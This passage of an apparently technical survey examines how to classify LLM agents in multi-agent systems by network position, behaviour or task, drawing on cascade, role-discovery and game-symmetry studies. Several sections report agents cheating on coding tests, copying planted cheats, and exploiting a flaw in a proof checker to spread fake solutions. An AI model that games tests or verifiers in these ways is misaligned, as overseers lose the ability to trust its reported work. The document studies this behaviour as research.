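The looser rules of equivalence put agents with different numbers of contacts in one class, so it is important to know whether the number affects behaviour. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, measured this directly. They showed the small open model Mistral 7B one of four political posts, told it that *m* of the *k* accounts it followed supported the post, and asked whether it would share the post. The prompt also described the agent as a user who tries to maximise engagement. They asked each question 200 times and defined

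f(*m*, *k*) = the share of answers that were "yes".

The agents had no memory and saw only the post, *m* and *k*, so two agents given the same three inputs had the same probability of sharing.

When 2 of an agent's 10 contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it with a probability of at most 0.01. When 20 of 100 contacts had shared it, the probability was between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. Agents with more contacts needed a smaller fraction of them to share first. Agents with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share once about 30% of those contacts had, compared with about 10% for agents with 152 contacts.

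This is a problem for regular equivalence. Let S be a class of accounts that share the post and N a class of accounts that don't. Agent *u* follows 2 accounts in S and 8 in N, while *v* follows 20 in S and 80 in N. Both receive ties from the same set of classes,

*r*(in(*u*)) = *r*(in(*v*)) = {S, N},

so regular equivalence can put them in one class, although *u* almost never shares and *v* often does. A rule that compared the fractions of ties to each class would make the same mistake, because both agents have 20% of their ties to S. Exact equivalence, which requires equal numbers of ties to each class, separates them.

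The difference grows over a whole cascade because the agents decide again whenever another contact shares. The probability that an agent has shared by the time *m* contacts have done so is

F(*m*, *k*) = 1 − [1 − f(1, *k*)] × [1 − f(2, *k*)] × … × [1 − f(*m*, *k*)].

By the time a fifth of their contacts have shared, *u* has had two chances to share and *v* has had twenty.

The same result matters when choosing a stochastic block model. A degree-corrected model could easily put *u* and *v* in one class, because it attributes their different numbers of contacts to individual activity. A plain model would tend to separate them, which is preferable if the operator wants to predict who will share. A tolerance that ignores a difference of one contact may do little harm among agents with a hundred contacts, but the difference between zero and one sharing contact matters because an agent with none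 never sees the post. An agent with one sharing contact out of three shared a post about gun rights with probability 0.82, and each of the other three posts with probability at most 0.23.

Baumann and Starnini then tested whether f could predict cascades among 1,000 agents. Simulations that drew each decision from f closely matched those in which the language model made every decision, though two posts spread slightly earlier than predicted. When they replaced f with its average over agents with different numbers of contacts, the predictions were often badly wrong. On networks with a few large hubs, the averaged version predicted that a tiny number of initial sharers would start a large cascade, whereas the measured f required 4% to 13% of agents. This error disappears if every agent has the same number of contacts.

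The prompt gave the agents *m* and *k* as two numbers in a sentence. Agents that read a hundred separate messages might respond differently, and other models might not follow the same pattern. The result still shows that agents in the same regular class can behave very differently, even when they share a model and a prompt.

### One cheater among 256 agents

Agents with the same number of contacts can also behave differently if their contacts do different things. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent read six neighbours' code from the previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents submitted honest code, and the other 191 made their own choices.

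In the clustered networks, the agents were arranged on a grid that wrapped around at the edges. If we ignore which agents were planted, every position is the same, so automorphic equivalence puts all 256 agents in one class. Structural equivalence puts each agent in its own class, because no two have the same six neighbours. Neither grouping helps predict which agents will cheat, but across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

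Contact probably explains less of this gap than it appears to. In the first round after the planted cheat, only the planted agent's six neighbours, at most 3% of the 191 agents, could have seen a cheat. But 11% of agents cheated in that round when the honest agents posted no warnings, so most of the cheaters could not have seen a neighbour cheat. In a separate experiment, Vaid found that agents cheated in 14% of cases after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, but in only 2 of 314 cases when the record was empty. Many agents may therefore have cheated because they had all seen honest code fail.

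Cheating also depended on the task. Some of the networks worked on a second problem, where none of the 3,055 recorded submissions was a cheat, although the planted agent still cheated. If the 2% figure includes these submissions, part of the gap between 44% and 2% comes from the difference between the problems. Contact still seems to have had an effect, because cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Vaid's smaller experiments give stronger evidence because they changed only what agents could see. For GPT-5.6 Luna, adding one accepted cheat to the record raised cheating from 44% to 96%.

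Positions can take account of contact if the operator first labels agents by behaviour. If the known cheater starts in a class of its own, the splitting procedure for regular equivalence would separate its neighbours from everyone else in the first round, then divide the others by their distance from the cheater in later rounds. These classes would show which agents are exposed to the cheat, but they would be useful only for that cheat and that moment.

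### Why another study found that topology hardly matters

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Groups of 12 agents, connected in a ring, star, small-world network or complete network, exchanged opinions for eight rounds about whether a claim was true. Changing the network moved a model's final average confidence in false claims by at most 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82.

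| | Vaid | Dhayalkar |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in a network | 256 | 12 |
| What an agent reads each round | Code from six neighbours | One neighbour's opinion |
| Outcome | Whether an agent cheats | Confidence in a claim |
| Main comparison | Agents with and without a cheating neighbour | Whole groups with different networks or models |
| Result | 44% against 2% | At most 0.11 for the network, up to 0.82 for the model |

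The most important difference is that Vaid's main figures compare agents within a network, while Dhayalkar's compare the averages of whole groups. A network can determine which agents cheat first without much effect on how many eventually cheat. When Vaid compared whole networks, cheating reached 34% in random networks and 26% in clustered ones. This difference is about as modest as Dhayalkar's, and the experiment was too small to establish it firmly. The two also agree that the base model matters greatly. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, never copied the accepted cheat.

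The tasks may explain more of the contrast. A cheat gives an agent working code that it might not have written by itself, so it matters which agents receive it. Dhayalkar's agents all had the claim from the start, and each model tended to drift towards its own level of confidence. Many small changes in the same direction could bring the agents to similar levels of confidence, whatever their position in the network.

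Dhayalkar's design also limited the effect the network could have. Each agent heard from only one neighbour at a time, so the hub of a star read no more per round than anyone else, and the number of contacts could not influence an agent in the way Baumann and Starnini observed. The groups were also small enough for opinions to reach everyone, since no agent in a ring of 12 is more than six steps from another. In Vaid's clustered networks, by contrast, a cheat could travel at most four steps during the experiment, reaching at most 60 of the other 255 agents. Dhayalkar also simulated groups of 10,000 and again found almost no effect of connectivity on the average, but those agents still heard from only one neighbour per round.

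In a third experiment, reported in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated up to 100,000 agents that met in pairs and tried to choose the same word, using response probabilities measured from four language models. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word usually won on every network. But agreement took up to 12 times as long on the sparsest network.

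For one pair of words, agents using Llama's responses never agreed when anyone could meet anyone, but always agreed when each could meet only four fixed neighbours in a network. The effect disappeared when Passaro and colleagues kept each agent's number of contacts the same but reshuffled them before every meeting. Agreement therefore depended on meeting the same neighbours repeatedly, not only on how many neighbours each agent had.

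Hubs in these simulations behaved much like other agents but had far more influence. They reached a given rate of agreement only slightly earlier than agents with few contacts, even though they had taken part in roughly eight times as many meetings. On the network with the largest hubs, the median size of the stubborn minority needed to overturn an established word was 3% of agents if its members were hubs, 16% if they were placed at random, and 35% if they had few contacts. An operator may therefore have good reason to put hubs in a separate class even if they behave much like other agents.

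### Agents that act alike without contact

A shared base model can act like the rain in Weber's example. Agents that have never interacted may make the same mistake because the model tends to make it, and a change to the model or to a shared prompt can alter all of them at once. Anderson warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that misbehaviour arising from an agent's situation may be correlated across copies for this reason.

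Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, measured how much agents' opinions converge without contact. They gave 25 agents different personas and opinions on topics such as immigration, and had them discuss one topic for ten rounds. In a matching run, the same agents saw only their own earlier replies. Their opinions still became more alike, with variance falling by an average of 44%, almost all of it between the first and second rounds.

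One of the connected networks came from a stochastic block model with two blocks. Two agents were tied with probability 0.44 if they were in the same block and 0.11 otherwise. The variance fell by 82% on this network, so an analyst without the solo runs could easily attribute the whole drop to contact between agents. After correction for the number of tests, the two blocks' average opinions differed significantly in only 1 of 36 runs. In nine of the runs, however, all the agents had reached the same opinion, so no difference was possible.

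The agents within each block are stochastically equivalent because Fadel and colleagues built the network that way. But the two blocks began with a similar mix of opinions and had the same kind of task, so there was little reason for them to diverge. The experiment shows that wiring agents into blocks need not make the blocks behave differently, but it doesn't test whether coordinators and workers, which have different ties and tasks, would behave differently.

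If models differ between positions, the same confound can make positions look more informative than they are. Suppose lead B has three workers on a model that cheats 60% of the time, and lead C has three on a model that cheats 5% of the time. The workers never read one another's code, and their leads don't affect whether they cheat. Two of B's workers make the same choice with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and two of C's workers do so with probability 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905. A worker from B and a worker from C make the same choice with probability 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.41. An analyst would find that structurally equivalent workers behave more alike, although the model accounts for the whole difference. If the workers in each team also exchanged messages, contact would appear to explain the similarity equally well.

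Agents on the same model may also agree without influencing each other much. *Contagion Networks* (2026) measured how strongly one agent's preferences when judging answers passed to another. The effect within a model family was between 0.14 and 0.30, compared with 0.85 to 1.3 in earlier work on two different models. The lower figures come from only two repetitions, and the studies may differ in other ways. The effect may be smaller because agents on the same model already have similar preferences, which leaves less to pass on.

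When agents choose their own contacts, they can also be alike before they connect. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents first tended to follow others with a similar style of gender expression, and only later shifted their own style towards that of the accounts they followed. A single snapshot of the network would not have separated these two effects.

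However, agents that share a model don't always act alike. The news site tbreak describes an experiment at Google DeepMind in which 100 agents on Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on mathematical conjectures and shared a library of results. After one agent found a flaw in the proof checker, fake solutions spread to the remaining problems within 27 minutes. Another group of agents audited the fakes, warned their peers and filed complaints. All the agents had the same model and could use the same library, so an operator couldn't have used either fact to predict which agents would cheat and which would object.

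An operator could separate these causes by randomly assigning two models within each position. Differences between agents on the same model in different positions would suggest an effect of position, or of the prompts and tasks that go with it, while differences between models within a position would suggest an effect of the model. The operator could test for contact by planting a harmless but recognisable habit in one randomly chosen agent and comparing the agents that read its messages with structurally equivalent agents that don't. Matching runs, one without the planted habit and one in which the agents work alone, would show how often the habit appears anyway.

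## Same ties, different agents: roles found in behaviour and in the task

In the experiments on cheating and cascades, agents with similar ties often behaved differently because their base models, prompts or memories differed. Researchers can avoid this problem by grouping agents by what they do, or by the task they face, instead of by their ties. This is most useful in a team where the ties contain almost no information.

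Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) studied such a team in *ExRole*. Three agents answer questions that require facts from several documents. They take turns in a fixed order, with at most six turns in total. On each turn, an agent either searches for documents or gives the final answer, and it can also post a short message on a board that all three read.

An operator could draw this team as a network in two ways. If every agent has a tie to everyone who reads its messages, all three are structurally equivalent under the relaxed version of the rule. If a tie runs from each speaker to the next, the agents form a ring. Structural equivalence then puts each agent in its own class, while automorphic equivalence puts all three in one class, because rotating the ring leaves it unchanged. None of these results depends on what the agents do.

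### From turns to roles

ExRole uses the records of earlier episodes to find roles, which here are patterns of behaviour rather than patterns of ties. For MuSiQue, one of the question sets, the records covered 64 episodes and 323 turns.

The method describes each turn with 30 numbers. Fourteen summarise the agent's behaviour so far, such as how often it has searched and how often it has found useful evidence. Four count its searches, answers, messages and turns. Five describe the whole team, two give the progress of the episode and the turns remaining, and five encode the current action. None of these numbers shows which agent wrote to which.

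A neural network then converts these numbers into a new set of coordinates. During training it has to predict three things from them: the same agent's next action, whether that agent will find useful evidence later, and the final reward of the episode. The training minimises

error on next action + error on later evidence + 0.5 × (error on final reward)².

The network receives only the episode up to the current turn and has to predict the later events. Turns that tend to lead to similar events should therefore end up close together, even if they look somewhat different.

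Next, *k*-means, a standard clustering method, divides the turns into groups. Liu and colleagues asked for three groups on MuSiQue, to match the three agents. Fixed rules then compare each group with four templates, Researcher, Coordinator, Verifier and Analyst. For example, a group with many early searches fits the Researcher template, and one with late answers supported by evidence fits the Verifier. The matching template supplies a written instruction, and each agent in a new team receives one of these instructions for the whole episode. The method therefore learns which behaviours belong together but not the set of possible roles, which people chose in advance.

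The procedure clusters individual turns, so one agent's first turn may fall among the researchers and its last among the verifiers. This fits the argument in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* that an agent's role depends on the task context. The clusters may partly reflect the rotation, because the 30 numbers include the timing of turns and the same agent always speaks in turns 1 and 4. When Liu and colleagues repeated the procedure three times on the same 323 turns, the adjusted Rand index between the results ranged from 0.61 to 0.85, so the clusters are only moderately stable.

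### Earlier role discovery in games

The idea comes from reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error from rewards. *ROMA* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2020) trained teams of units to fight battles in the video game StarCraft II. A neural network gives each unit a role based on what that unit currently observes, and the role determines how the unit acts. The training encourages roles that an observer could infer from behaviour. It also pushes any two units to have either similar roles or clearly different behaviour. In one battle, roles depended on the units' positions at the start and on their remaining health by the eighth step.

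*RODE* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) groups actions instead of agents. It learns how each action affects the team's reward and what the units observe next, then clusters actions with similar effects, such as attacks on the same type of enemy. Each role gets one cluster. A selector assigns every unit a role for a fixed number of steps, during which the unit can use only that role's actions.

Units in both systems can change roles during a battle, while agents in ExRole keep theirs for the whole episode. Neither system uses a network of messages to find its roles.

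### How much of the gain comes from roles

After assigning the roles, Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning on 512 questions to train the team's base model, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. In one of two variants, they also gave each role a partly separate set of trainable weights. This made no reliable difference, so the table shows the simpler variant. Each score is the percentage of 200 questions for which the answer exactly matched the reference, ignoring details such as capital letters.

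| | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExRole | 31.5 | 49.0 | 30.0 |
| Three agents, no roles | 20.0 | 38.0 | 33.5 |
| Three agents, hand-written roles | 13.0 | 31.5 | 33.0 |
| Three agents, random role prompts | 16.5 | 36.0 | 34.5 |
| Three agents, learned roles shuffled | 8.5 | 42.3 | 33.5 |
| One agent | 16.5 | 36.5 | 27.0 |

On MuSiQue, ExRole scored 11.5 points higher than the team without roles. Shuffling the learned roles reduced the score to 8.5%, which suggests that a mismatched role can be worse than none. But on 2WikiMultiHopQA, the shuffled roles did better than no roles. On HotpotQA, where the agents had to search the whole of Wikipedia, ExRole did worse than every other three-agent team.

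Much of the gain on MuSiQue may have come from training. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues trained four teams for the same number of steps, with and without the learned roles, and with and without extra credit for useful individual turns.

| | Credit for individual turns | No credit for individual turns |
|---|---|---|
| Learned roles | 30.0 | 29.5 |
| No roles | 26.5 | 29.0 |

The trained team with neither feature scored 29.0%, which is 9.0 points above the team without roles in the main comparison. Liu and colleagues do not make clear whether that earlier team had any comparable training. If it had none, training could account for up to 9.0 of the 11.5 points gained, or 78%. Among the four trained teams, learned roles added 3.5 points (seven of 200 questions) with credit for individual turns and 0.5 points (one question) without it. Each team was trained only once, so even the larger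 difference could be noise.

### Moving roles between agents

The evidence that roles affect behaviour is stronger. Liu and colleagues varied the trained models' speaking order and role assignments separately, so that every agent played every role early, in the middle and late in the rotation. The Researcher searched in 96.6% of its turns, the Analyst in 85.8% and the Verifier in 61.3%. Adding the role to a statistical model that already included the agent and the stage reduced its error in predicting the action by about 19%. Two agents with the same role chose actions in almost the same proportions, and the difference between roles was 48 to 60 times larger than the difference between such agents.

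This is less surprising given that the agents share a base model and each role comes with an instruction about what to do. Hand-written roles might well pass the same test. The experiment shows that the agents carry out their roles in any speaking position, but it doesn't show that the clusters are the best way to divide the work. Speaking order still affected accuracy. The team did best when the Verifier spoke first, which is odd because its job is to check the others.

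ExRole uses its clusters to instruct new teams. An operator who only wanted to sort existing agents could stop after the clustering and see which cluster holds most of each agent's turns. These groups would reflect the agents' current behaviour, so a new base model or prompt could change them even if the agents' jobs stayed the same.

### Agents that could trade places in the task

Wang and Lawry (2026), in *On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems*, define sameness by the task instead. They describe a task as a game with possible states, the actions open to each agent, what each agent observes, the probabilities of moving between states, and each agent's rewards. A joint policy π gives every agent a rule for choosing actions based on what it has done and observed so far.

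Now consider a relabelling *g* that moves agents into one another's places and renames the states, actions and observations to match. Let V(*i*, π, *x*) be the total reward that agent *i* can expect under π from situation *x*, which includes the state and everyone's history. The relabelling is a symmetry if

V(*g*(*i*), *g*(π), *g*(*x*)) = V(*i*, π, *x*)

for every agent, every joint policy and every situation. Two agents have the same type if some symmetry moves one into the other's place.

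Wang and Lawry give the example of two agents in mirrored roles. One turns right when it sees an obstacle on its left, and the other turns left when it sees one on its right. Their actions match once the relabelling swaps left with right.

Like automorphic equivalence, this definition depends on whether a relabelling can exchange two agents. But the relabelling must preserve expected rewards, and the definition doesn't involve ties.

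Because the condition covers every possible policy, an agent's type depends on its task and not on its base model or current behaviour. Two agents with the same task and rewards could share a type even if one ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, which readily copied cheats in Vaid's experiments, and the other on Claude Opus 5.5, which never did.

### Equal averages from different rules

A stricter test would require the relabelling to preserve the game's transition probabilities, observations and rewards separately. This is the closer counterpart of preserving every tie. Wang and Lawry prove that agents who pass the stricter test always have the same type, but that agents can have the same type without passing it.

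The counterexample has two agents and two rounds. In each round both agents choose 0 or 1, and the game moves to a low, medium or high state, worth 0, 1 or 2 points. An agent earns two points for choosing 1 and another point if the choices match, plus the points for the current and next states. The table shows what happens when the choices differ.

| Agent 1 chooses | Agent 2 chooses | Low | Medium | High | Average points |
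|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 5/12 | 1/6 | 5/12 | 1 |

If the agents swap choices, the chance of the medium state falls from 1/3 to 1/6, so the swap doesn't preserve the transition probabilities. Wang and Lawry show that no other relabelling passes the stricter test either. But the average stays at 1 point, and the agents' next observations are equally likely in both cases. Swapping the agents therefore never changes their expected rewards, so they have the same type.

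The agents may still differ in ways that matter to an operator. When they trade choices, the variance of the next state's points rises from 2/3 to 5/6, because the low and high states become more likely. Wang and Lawry acknowledge that their definition compares only expected values. An operator worried about rare, harmful outcomes would have reason to prefer the stricter test.

### The same ties with different rewards

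Agents with identical ties can have different types. Suppose lead B sends one task each to workers E and F, and each worker replies once. A worker can answer quickly or check its answer first. E earns a point for a quick answer and nothing for a checked one, while F earns a point either way.

The log contains one request and one reply for each worker, so E and F are structurally equivalent. But E earns nothing if it always checks, and F has no policy that earns nothing, so no relabelling can match them. Only E has a reason to skip the check, and the ties don't record this.

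The definition can also give the same type to workers with opposite incentives. If F instead earns a point only for a checked answer, swapping E with F, and "quick" with "checked", preserves both workers' rewards. E and F therefore have the same type if B's reward doesn't depend on their choices. If B earns a point for every checked answer, they have different types again, because the swap would turn two checked answers, worth two points to B, into two quick ones worth nothing.

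An operator could avoid the problem by not allowing "quick" to swap with "checked". Wang and Lawry let the modeller choose which relabellings to consider, but the reasons for the choice must not depend on the desired result.

Agents with the same reward don't necessarily have the same type either. In another of Wang and Lawry's examples, two agents each receive one point if agent 1 chooses 1 and nothing otherwise. They share a goal, but agent 2 has no influence over whether they reach it.

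These types would be hard to use in practice. An operator would need a complete description of the game, but most language-model agents have only written instructions and perhaps some performance targets. Wang and Lawry offer no general procedure for finding symmetries. Their types are also exact, so a tiny difference in rewards can put two agents in different types. A type isn't always the grouping an operator needs. For example, the five customer-service agents with a shared payment limit probably had different types because they had different targets.

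### Adding content to the ties

A defender of the network approach could reply that the networks in these examples leave out more than they need to. An analyst could add what the messages are about, which tools each agent can use and what it has permission to do.

*Topic and Role Discovery in Social Networks* (McCallum, Wang and Corrada-Emmanuel, 2007) used the content of human email, as well as who wrote to whom, to find people's roles. The paper noted that earlier work had modelled the links between people but not the language of their messages. Its model learns which topics each sender discusses with each recipient, and an extension represents roles explicitly.

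Bouveyron, Latouche and Zreik (2016), in *The Stochastic Topic Block Model for the Clustering of Vertices in Networks*, combined topics with a stochastic block model. The words of a message depend on the classes of its sender and receiver, just as the probability of a tie does. If a message goes from class *q* to class *r*, the probability that any given word in it is *v* is

Σ_k θ_qrk β_kv,

where θ_qrk is the share of topic *k* in messages from *q* to *r*, and β_kv is the probability of word *v* in topic *k*. Two nodes belong together if they contact the same classes at similar rates and discuss similar topics with them.

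One of their simulations resembles the problem of agents with the same ties. It has 100 nodes in two groups, and every pair has the same 25% chance of a tie. One group discusses one topic internally, the other discusses a second, and messages between the groups are about a third. An ordinary block model can't find the groups, and its average adjusted Rand index was 0.01. When the model also used the text of the messages, the average was 1.00.

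The test was easy in some respects. Bouveyron and colleagues took the messages from news articles on very different subjects, such as black holes and a royal birth, and gave the model the number of groups and topics to find. When they drew 40% of the words from other topics, the average index fell to 0.59 and varied widely between networks. Agents' messages may be even harder to tell apart, since a coder and a reviewer working on the same program use much the same words.

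Text and ties can also complement each other. In another simulation with the same 40% of misplaced words, the groups had clearly different ties. A text-only model recovered the topics poorly, with an index of 0.21, while the combined model scored 0.99.

Bouveyron and colleagues also applied the model to 20,940 emails among 149 employees of the energy company Enron in the last months of 2001. They merged all the emails from one person to another into a single text, which left 1,234 ties, and the model found ten groups and five topics. Merging loses the order of the messages but keeps the mixture of topics. Mixed membership models can't separate an agent's two jobs if it does both for the same partner. Keeping the mixture of topics partly solves this problem, because such agents could form a class whose messages mix two topics.

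However, what agents say can easily outweigh whom they contact in this model. Each simulated message had 150 words, so every tie supplied one observation about who contacts whom and 150 about what they discuss. If agents on different base models use different vocabulary for the same work, the classes may reflect the base models instead of the jobs.

### Adding tools and permissions

Structural equivalence, the oldest definition, can also take tools and permissions into account. As in the customer-service workflow, the analyst can add a "can use" relation from agents to tools, and another relation for permissions. If only worker E can run tests, it no longer has the same ties as F. The roles in ExRole could also become ties to a search tool, with strengths of 0.97 for the Researcher, 0.86 for the Analyst and 0.61 for the Verifier. Rewards can be added as labels on the agents.

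Under any of the exact rules, adding a relation or label can split a class but never merge two. Five yes-or-no permissions allow 32 combinations, enough to give each of the nine agents in the tree its own class. Statistical models tolerate some differences, but the analyst still has to decide how much a shared tool should count compared with a shared contact.

The task can also be represented as a network. Wang and Lawry cite earlier work that represents a game as a graph and finds the game's symmetries as automorphisms, which is automorphic equivalence applied to a much richer network. But such a graph describes the rules of the game, not who exchanges messages with whom. It also preserves each part of the game separately, so it would put the two agents in the two-round example into different classes even though they have the same type.

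### What is left of the interaction pattern

The original method needed only a log of who contacted whom, and the richer network loses much of that advantage. Message text isn't available on an encrypted network such as Pilot Protocol. An operator who can see every agent's tools, permissions and targets may be able to sort the agents in a spreadsheet without drawing a network.

However, content doesn't always make the ties redundant. Suppose ten agents in two groups of five all message one another equally often, and each discusses code within its own group and budgets with the other group. Grouping them by ties alone puts all ten in one class. Listing each agent's topics doesn't separate them either, because every agent discusses code with four partners and budgets with five. But if the analyst treats "discusses code with" and "discusses budgets with" as separate relations, the relaxed version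 of structural equivalence recovers the two groups exactly. This is still grouping by interaction pattern, because the groups depend on who discusses what with whom.

An operator can test for this by randomly reassigning the partners in the log while keeping each agent's tools, permissions and number of messages on each topic the same. If the classes stay the same, they came from the agents' individual attributes rather than from the network. In the example of ten agents, the two groups would disappear after this reassignment.
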